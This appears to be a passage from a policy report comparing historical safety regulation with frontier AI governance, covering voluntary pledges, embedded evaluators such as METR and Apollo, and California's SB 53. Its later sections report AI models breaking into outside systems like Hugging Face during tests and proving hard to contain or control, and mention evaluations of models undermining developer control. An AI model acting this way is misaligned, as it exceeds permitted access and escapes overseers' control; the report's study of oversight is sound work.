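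The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had access to nuclear plants. It licensed and inspected them, and had begun to station inspectors permanently at some sites. But it concentrated on equipment and gave much less attention to how utilities trained operators or learned from each other's mistakes, so its access did not help much in overseeing those practices.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules on training and control rooms and placed resident inspectors at every plant. The utilities also voluntarily set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal (2010) reports that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it. INPO sent experienced plant operators to look for bad practice, and by the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill it was visiting 66 sites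 every two years. Oil & Gas Journal reports that each inspection lasted five to six weeks.

Utilities had strong financial reasons to cooperate. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, the owners of all American reactors share the cost of a major accident at any one of them. The nuclear advocate Devanney argues that the utilities grasped this only after Three Mile Island, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a major utility-owned insurer requires its members to join INPO.

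INPO could also take its findings to people with more power. Trout describes a case in which a utility's managers ignored INPO's warnings. INPO then shared the warnings with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO made the plants. Trout cites researchers who consider it very effective. In 2009 the industry told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from commercial reactors had injured no member of the American public in over 50 years. About 20 of those years came before INPO existed, so INPO cannot be responsible for the whole record. The NRC's new rules took effect at about the same time as INPO started, and nobody can separate their effects from INPO's.

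After the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission suggested that oil companies might create something similar. Its report described self-policing "as an important supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The journal's commentary noted that offshore drilling involves more companies and more varied technology, and that their cooperation could raise antitrust concerns and expose trade secrets.

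Frontier AI has few leading companies, which should make peer inspection easier. But most utilities had local monopolies and little to lose by showing each other their methods, while AI developers compete directly. INPO also developed alongside an agency that could already close a plant.

### Bhopal

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing thousands of people and injuring hundreds of thousands. A safety team from the American parent company had reported serious hazards there in 1982, and a local journalist had published warnings. Three months before the disaster, an internal report at a sister plant in West Virginia warned that a runaway reaction could occur in a tank of the same chemical. The American public learned of that report only after the disaster. On the night of the leak, a refrigeration unit that should have cooled the Bhopal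 tank was switched off, and a flare that could have burned off escaping gas was out of service.

In August 1985 a second accident, a leak at the West Virginia plant, sent more than 100 people to hospital. The following year Congress passed a law requiring plants to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they held. The law also created the Toxics Release Inventory. The measured effects of the inventory are uncertain, as are those of Responsible Care, the industry's own programme.

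Neither measure let an outsider check whether a plant's refrigeration unit was running. The inventory mainly collected figures on routine pollution rather than sudden accidents like Bhopal. Federal rules requiring companies to analyse and control the risk of such accidents came later, from OSHA in 1992 and the EPA in 1996. Most plants did not have to comply with the EPA's rule until 1999, almost 15 years after Bhopal.

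Liability did little to make up for the gap in regulation. Union Carbide settled with the Indian government in 1989 for $470 million over the Bhopal gas leak, which was less than $1,000 for each of the more than 500,000 people injured.

### Asilomar

The early rules on recombinant DNA, a technique that combines genetic material from different organisms, came before the technique had hurt anyone. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. They worried, for example, that gut bacteria carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger.

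The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on this idea in June 1976. They prohibited a few kinds of experiment, such as those using genes for the most powerful toxins. They set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest, and also required riskier work to use weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

These rules were unusual because the people with inside knowledge had warned of the risks themselves, before most of them had a product to protect. NIH could enforce the rules easily because it funded much of the research and could withdraw its grants. It left routine checks mostly to committees at each university, and private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

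In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the NIH rules on recombinant DNA research by using a DNA carrier that the agency had not yet certified. The public found out months later from an article in *Science*.

The guidelines also hindered some research. A Harvard team had to take its work on human insulin to a high-security laboratory in Britain, where its experiment failed. The company Genentech produced human insulin first by using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

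NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as tests showed that the standard laboratory bacteria were very unlikely to cause disease. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt from the strictest requirements. Some of the scientists who had called for the pause came to think it had been unnecessary. If they were right, the mistake did fairly little harm, because NIH could revise the guidelines without a new law and had a committee whose job included revising them. In the earlier calculation of when to act, the chance of a needless rule surviving would be low here.

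### Tobacco

Governments acted much later on cigarettes than on recombinant DNA, though they had much better evidence against cigarettes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how research in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. A 1954 American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a 52% higher death rate.

The companies' own research supported the same conclusion, but in public they emphasised uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The companies also funded organisations that would call for further study.

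The US Surgeon General confirmed the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1964. The first federal minimal standard took effect two years later and required a single line on each packet saying that smoking may be hazardous, a mild wording the companies had lobbied for. It also prevented states from requiring stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. A 1969 law replaced that standard, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that the newer law, unlike the original, blocked some lawsuits accusing cigarette makers of failing to warn smokers.

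Leaks and lawsuits exposed tobacco companies' internal research decades after it began. In a 1998 settlement, the largest companies agreed to payments that Bommasani and colleagues put at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Congress did not give the FDA power to inspect cigarette factories and demand companies' health research until 2009.

Bommasani and colleagues stress that they are not attributing the tobacco companies' motives to AI companies. The history of smoking is still a warning about the option value of waiting. Waiting produced plenty of evidence, but the tobacco companies kept some of it secret and spent heavily to make the rest look doubtful.

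### How long inspection took

| Case | Early warning | First new rule | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide in the US | Reports of nerve damage, about 1961 | Approval and proof of effectiveness, 1962 | Wider powers in the same law |
| Three Mile Island | Similar incident, 1977 | Stricter training and equipment rules, from 1979 | Already under way, then expanded |
| Bhopal and the US response | Company safety survey, 1982 | Public reporting, 1986 | Accident-prevention rules, 1992 and 1996 |
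| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' letter, 1974 | Research guidelines, 1976 | Mostly by universities' own committees |
| Tobacco in the US | Medical studies, early 1950s | One-line warning, 1966 | Federal powers, 2009 |

Inspection followed quickly where an agency already had inspectors in the industry, as with drugs and nuclear power. Where no agency did, the first rule dealt with information, and checks on the underlying practice took much longer. Five well-known cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest that a modest early law is more useful if it also creates an agency with staff and some right of access, because a later government can extend that access after an accident.

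Waiting for a disaster doesn't guarantee a well-designed rule either. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* (2026) argues that the drug laws of 1938 and 1962, both responses to public outcry, tied drug development to animal tests that often mislead. Thalidomide itself does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals. The article is too harsh when it treats the animal-testing requirement as the laws' main accomplishment, since the 1962 law also required proper human trials. But Congress kept that animal-testing requirement until 2022.

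### Are early rules usually false alarms?

Critics of precaution often say that early rules tend to address dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They searched the literature, interviewed experts, including some from industry, and collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation.

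They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the activity did not pose that risk. Their list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| People raised an alarm, but no government regulated | 11 |
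| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged sensitive forests in the eastern United States, although some critics had called it harmless. The claim that a common childhood vaccine causes autism was false, but it was not a case of overregulation because no government restricted the vaccine.

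The four genuine false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiated food, a plan to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned, and a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu. Only the first two of these measures were standards for firms.

The swine flu campaign is a good example of the evidence dilemma. After a new strain infected soldiers at an army base and killed one, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection before officials suspended the campaign over a rare nerve disease, which was several times more common among the vaccinated. The epidemic never came. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but some officials thought distribution would then take too long, and the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea.

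The review is strong evidence against the critics' own examples but weaker evidence about early rules in general. The 88 cases are accusations that people chose to publish, and 11 of them involved no regulation, so 4 in 88 is not the share of early rules that prove unnecessary.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. It leaves out all 32 undecided cases, although some of those risks may never be confirmed or ruled out. If half of the 32 were false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 20. The definition also does not cover a rule that addresses a real danger but costs far too much. Hansen and Tickner put nuclear power among the cases where critics took too narrow a view, partly because reactors were expensive and left radioactive waste. The expense helps explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but it does not show whether the safety rules were worth the cost they added.

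Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their finding fits the cases they examined, but they go too far in concluding that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

### The 1958 food additives law

The best counterexample is probably a 1958 American law that made companies prove an additive safe before using it in food. Two of the four false alarms, irradiated food and saccharin, arose under it.

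Irradiation kills bacteria and insects in food. Because the law treated radiation as an additive, each use needed approval. The FDA allowed a few uses in the 1960s, then withdrew permission for canned bacon in 1968 after a review found problems in animals that had eaten irradiated food, including fewer surviving offspring. It approved no other uses until 1983, when it allowed irradiated spices.

Hansen and Tickner think the 1968 decision was reasonable. But the usual way of proving an additive safe did not suit irradiation. Researchers would have had to isolate every chemical that radiation creates in food and feed each one to animals, which was impossible. They tried heavily irradiated food instead, and the animals refused to eat it. The delay may have been expensive. By one estimate, food poisoning cost the United States up to $5.3 billion a year, and government economists estimated that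 irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs. Still, many shoppers avoided irradiated food even after the FDA approved it, and better hygiene could have prevented some of the same illness.

The law also contained the Delaney Clause, which, according to FDA's *Part III*, "banned any carcinogenic additive". The clause makes no exception for a tiny dose or for a cancer that occurs only in animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin after studies found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and Congress had to pass a law to keep it on sale with a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the effect does not occur in people, but the label remained until 2000. In January 2025 the FDA banned a red food dye under a similar clause for colourings, although it said that the way the dye causes cancer in rats does not occur in humans.

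Hansen and Tickner suggest that governments can catch overregulation quickly. The Delaney Clause is evidence against this, because it has stayed in force for decades after the science behind it became outdated. NIH's guidelines dealt with an equally uncertain danger, but NIH could change them as evidence arrived, while the FDA has no power to make exceptions to the clause. For an early AI rule, the strictness of the first version may therefore matter less than whether the regulator can relax it.

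Inaction can be hard to reverse too. Bommasani and colleagues point out that researchers warned about weak computer security in the 1970s, when the internet was a small government project. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day. By then many of the weaknesses were part of the design, and they remained as the network grew.

### What leaves no record

Historians can study a disaster in detail, but an averted disaster usually looks like an unnecessary delay. People know that Kelsey was right to refuse thalidomide because other countries sold it. If every regulator had refused it, she might be known, if at all, for delaying a sleeping pill that seemed harmless.

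Needless rules are also easy to overlook, especially those that cost little to follow. The recombinant DNA guidelines are not among Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases, although many scientists came to think them excessive. Nobody can list the products that companies never developed because a rule discouraged them.

The surviving record can be very misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies are dangerous, and governments act early on 30, including 6 of the dangerous ones. The other 4 cause disasters, which people remember, while the 6 averted disasters and 24 needless rules attract little attention. Someone reading the history would conclude that governments nearly always act too late, although four out of five early rules were needless. The early rules would still have been worthwhile if a disaster did more than four times as much harm as a needless rule.

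The evidence about the firms themselves is also uneven. *A history of thalidomide in India* notes that the archives of the companies that made the drug are generally closed to outside researchers, so it relies partly on documents from a German criminal trial. Lawsuits likewise opened the tobacco companies' files. Historians therefore know most about the internal practices of firms that ended up in court, and much less about firms that were careful, or careless but lucky.

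## What AI companies did under public pressure and after serious incidents

AI companies have made public promises about safety since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check some of them. In July of that year, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to test their systems for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their models' weights. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

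At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework that set limits on acceptable risk, and would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those limits.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria. They searched for public evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each criterion by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

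The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 had published nothing that earned a point. Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, which must be a slip. The five companies that scored met at most two of the three criteria, so the average can't exceed 21%. The next weakest area was rewards for outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could cite an arrangement for sharing non-public information with a government.

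Some of the high scores are weak evidence of good practice. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make no such systems got the points automatically. Low scores don't necessarily show that a company broke its commitments, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how.

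The scores therefore measure only what companies publish. A company gets zero for a promise it keeps without disclosing that it did, and can get full marks for a policy it publishes but ignores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future commitments include a way for the public to verify them.

### Two indices of transparency and safety

The same limit applies to the scorecards that researchers update regularly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

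The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies. Still, some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

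IBM, which sells mainly to businesses, scored 95 on the index, and the other companies with business customers also did well. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum that were scored, all from an industry body for the largest developers, scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. If so, public rankings can get a large developer to disclose about as much as its rivals, but not much more.

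The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to grade safety as well as disclosure. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for keeping control of extremely capable AI, and none received more than a D+ in that area.

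The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Some had made the promise depend on what their competitors did. These were among the most demanding promises companies had made, and the economic model of racing firms suggests why they are hard to keep. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described a voluntary system that was already weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

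The institute has campaigned for strict limits on advanced AI since at least 2023, when it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, so it is not a neutral judge. But its findings that the companies weakened their pledges are based on the companies' own documents, which anyone can compare with the earlier versions.

Later events illustrated how little such grades reveal about conduct. The panel used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that during one of its tests, its models had broken into another company's systems. Nobody could have learned from the published material how secure the test environment was. The incident doesn't prove the grade was wrong, since a company that runs more tests has more chances for one to go badly.

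### The break-ins, the letter and the resignations

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. A disclosure rule would not have helped during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know what its models had done.

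Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also entered outside systems during tests, and Google confirmed similar cases in September, as The Indian Express reported.

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

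The statement was more than staff putting pressure on their employers, since its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the wording. The signatories accepted that no company could slow down alone without losing ground to rivals, so they were asking for a rule as much as promising restraint.

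They also disagreed about what they wanted. The Decoder quotes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but who signed because they considered a plan better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, would prefer companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government intervenes. His position is close to the motive in the economic models, where firms restrain themselves to prevent a law. Critics suspected a different motive, and Fudenberg and Koh note warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

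Pressure grew in September. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), issued on 3 September by lawmakers behind three state laws, called the incidents "a warning shot to us all". The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Digital Market Reports reported that by early October the person who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports had also left and called the company's safety culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

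### First repairs

The companies first addressed the faults that the incidents had exposed. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. In October, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

Both steps are the kind of precaution a minimal standard might require, and the companies took them without such a standard. But outsiders know about them mainly from the companies' own descriptions, and can't easily check whether the research model is still out of use or whether OpenAI is training a similar one.

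OpenAI had also made a larger promise in its safety policy, which said it would pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk and not resume until it had built better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the break-in might have met the definition of "critical". OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. A promise like this is hard to enforce through public pressure because the company decides whether the condition has been met.

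### Letting evaluators in

In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for developers to slow down enough for safety work to catch up. He committed Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On 12 September, Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

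One practical argument for this kind of access was that outside testers had often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support it, since one of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

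Anthropic moved first, announcing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members received company equipment and office space.

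OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, bringing in METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception.

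| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | A set scope for each organisation |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages them | Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Can the company block a report? | No | No, but it can ask for a delay |
| Can it remove information? | Yes, in categories agreed beforehand | Yes, if the information is confidential |

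Researchers said OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat, where an assessor might find problems that nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to staff it had not approved in advance.

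In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but he thought it clearly fell short of the original commitment. He also praised OpenAI for voluntarily publishing data soon afterwards on how well successive base models predicted text. METR used the data to estimate how fast the company was progressing. Outsiders could analyse these figures for themselves, unlike most of what developers publish.

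### What METR found and what it could publish

The access at Anthropic has already led to two reports, which METR published on 5 November. Both are about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This use of AI takes place almost entirely out of public view.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as developers had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration but was very unsure. Anthropic broadly agreed.

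The reports also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was not false, but readers could easily have concluded that the figure was well below two.

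Anthropic's safety framework includes an early-warning threshold for faster research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed that threshold. Few outsiders could have reached that conclusion from public documents.

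METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, even though the categories for redaction were supposed to be narrow. The company said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

A British House of Commons committee asked about the missing evidence. In a letter of 4 December titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf to provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off the company continues to assess.

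The secrecy has a justification here, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could worsen the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. A government could avoid the trade-off between secrecy and oversight by sending inspectors who may read everything but must keep it confidential. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company decides whether even a parliamentary committee may see the details.

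METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and whether its conclusions depended on that evidence. Apollo negotiated a similar right with OpenAI to explain publicly what limited its work. Without these rights, readers could not tell an evaluator that found nothing from one that was not allowed to report what it found.

### How independent the evaluators are

Each company still chooses its own evaluators and can end the arrangement. Gujarat's factories had the same power over their auditors, and most of those auditors' reports were unreliable. Unlike those auditors, METR takes no payment for its assessments. Companies have given it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But an evaluator that depends on access may be reluctant to risk losing it.

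Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges says that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties.

METR's record is better than this criticism would predict. In May 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that put the risk from automated research very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because other evidence supported it, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An evaluator anxious to please the company would be unlikely to have published this review or the later finding about the threshold.

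The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way bank regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away if it dislikes their findings, and the examiners can call on a regulator with the power to make the bank change. METR can publish its opinion but then depends on someone else to act.

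### Doubts about unreleased models

Some of the strongest warnings came from the companies' own staff. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had both found their most powerful unreleased models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the companies could fix the problems, while others thought the companies should stop training. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

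OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold a model back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Anthropic's reply matters for judging voluntary restraint. A company that holds back a model loses sales, so the decision looks like a serious sacrifice, and the public can see that no new product has appeared. But the company may keep using the model internally, where some of the danger lies. A campaign that delayed a release could leave the riskiest use of the model untouched, and would make that use harder for outsiders to see.

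### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that many people would support stricter limits, but there is less evidence about what they would do to get them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing "superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*, cited the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% took a position similar to the statement's and 5% supported the status quo.

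The poll's sponsor was campaigning for the policy, and few people would oppose requiring AI to be "safe and controllable". Support might be lower if the question mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. Different wording would probably shrink the gap between 64% and 5% rather than reverse it, because the gap is so large. But the poll concerned a ban on a technology that did not yet exist, and people who support such a ban may have no view on whether inspectors should visit AI companies.

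In 2026, California invited all residents to say, through an online programme, how they wanted the state to handle AI. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. One participant wanted the state to make companies "open up their black box".

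Participants volunteered, so they probably cared more about AI than the average Californian, and the results cannot show what share of residents agrees. The results are more useful as a list of concerns. Accountability for harm was near the top, which fits the general support for liability, but only some comments were about companies' internal practices.

Neither result shows that the public can put much direct pressure on a frontier developer. A boycott works when customers leave, and agreeing with a statement in a poll takes much less commitment than cancelling a subscription. In this case, public opinion may have worked mainly by making politicians more likely to act.

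### Whether pressure, an incident or the law came first

The order of events helps to explain some of the companies' steps better than others.

| Step | What came shortly before | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller safety frameworks, by June 2026 | Approaching legal deadlines in the US and EU | The law |
| OpenAI withdraws its research model, July | The Hugging Face break-in | The incident |
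| Anthropic promises access to evaluators, September | Break-ins, the staff letter and growing political concern | Unclear |
| Altman makes a similar promise, 12 September | The same events and Anthropic's promise | Partly a rival's example |
| METR begins work at Anthropic, by 15 October | Anthropic's promise and an agreement with the White House | Unclear |
| OpenAI admits four assessors, November | Altman's promise and the same agreement | Unclear |

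The first two rows are fairly easy to explain. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks to the approaching deadlines, and a company that must publish a document by a certain date has an obvious reason to write it. OpenAI shut away one model soon after that model broke into another company, and the break-in is enough to explain the decision.

The evaluators are a much harder case, because the break-ins, public pressure and legal threats all came within a few weeks. The break-ins alarmed the public, which gave lawmakers a reason to threaten action. A promise made after all three could be a response to any of them. Even if a company acted only because it feared a law, the break-ins might still have been the underlying cause, since lawmakers might not have threatened action without them.

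Legal pressure had also begun before the break-ins. By July the federal government had made Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI delay a full release. The companies may already have been looking for ways to reassure officials before the incident at Hugging Face.

The companies' own explanations do not settle why they acted. Anthropic cites its wish to be publicly accountable, the September essay and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. A company may prefer to say it is keeping an agreement rather than reacting to an embarrassment, though it could be doing both.

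On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI announced its assessors. The lawsuit's filing cannot have caused OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, which Transluce had published three days earlier, but OpenAI might have known that the state was preparing a case.

Outside access was also growing before the summer. OpenAI had let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, released in 2023. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. If that trend had continued, evaluators might have moved into the companies' offices within a year or two without any break-in, so the incidents may have brought the move forward.

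A before-and-after study would need, for comparison, similar companies that had faced no incident or no legal threat, and hardly any exist. Every leading American developer faced the same news coverage and the same federal government, and several had incidents of their own. With so few companies, even a clear difference between two could come from their finances, their managers or the order in which they signed contracts.

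The terms of access may be more informative than the dates. Altman promised employee-like access when public attention was at its peak and a rival had just offered it, but two months later OpenAI delivered something narrower. This would be expected if companies under pressure gain more from announcing access than from the terms they deliver, although the time needed for security checks and contracts could also explain a cautious start. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should end around March 2027. If OpenAI then widens access without a new incident or legal deadline prompting it, that would be better evidence of voluntary restraint than anything the companies did in autumn 2026.

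## AI safety laws passed before governments could inspect

The first AI safety laws took effect before any government had its own inspectors working inside a frontier developer. Most of them make companies publish documents and report incidents, and leave inspection to later laws. They are an early test of whether a government can set a baseline first and find out what firms are doing afterwards. Five questions help to compare them:

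1. Which companies does the law cover?
2. What must those companies do?
3. Who decides whether a safety framework is good enough?
4. What can the government see?
5. What is the penalty for breaking the law?

### The bill that California vetoed

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was stricter on most of these points than the state laws that followed. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down.

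From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year, and the attorney general could have read the full audit report. This would have given the state some view of companies' practices from the start, although the developers would have hired the auditors. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations.

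### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to draft a new policy. Their report led to SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

The law, formally the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people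 or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Every covered company, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

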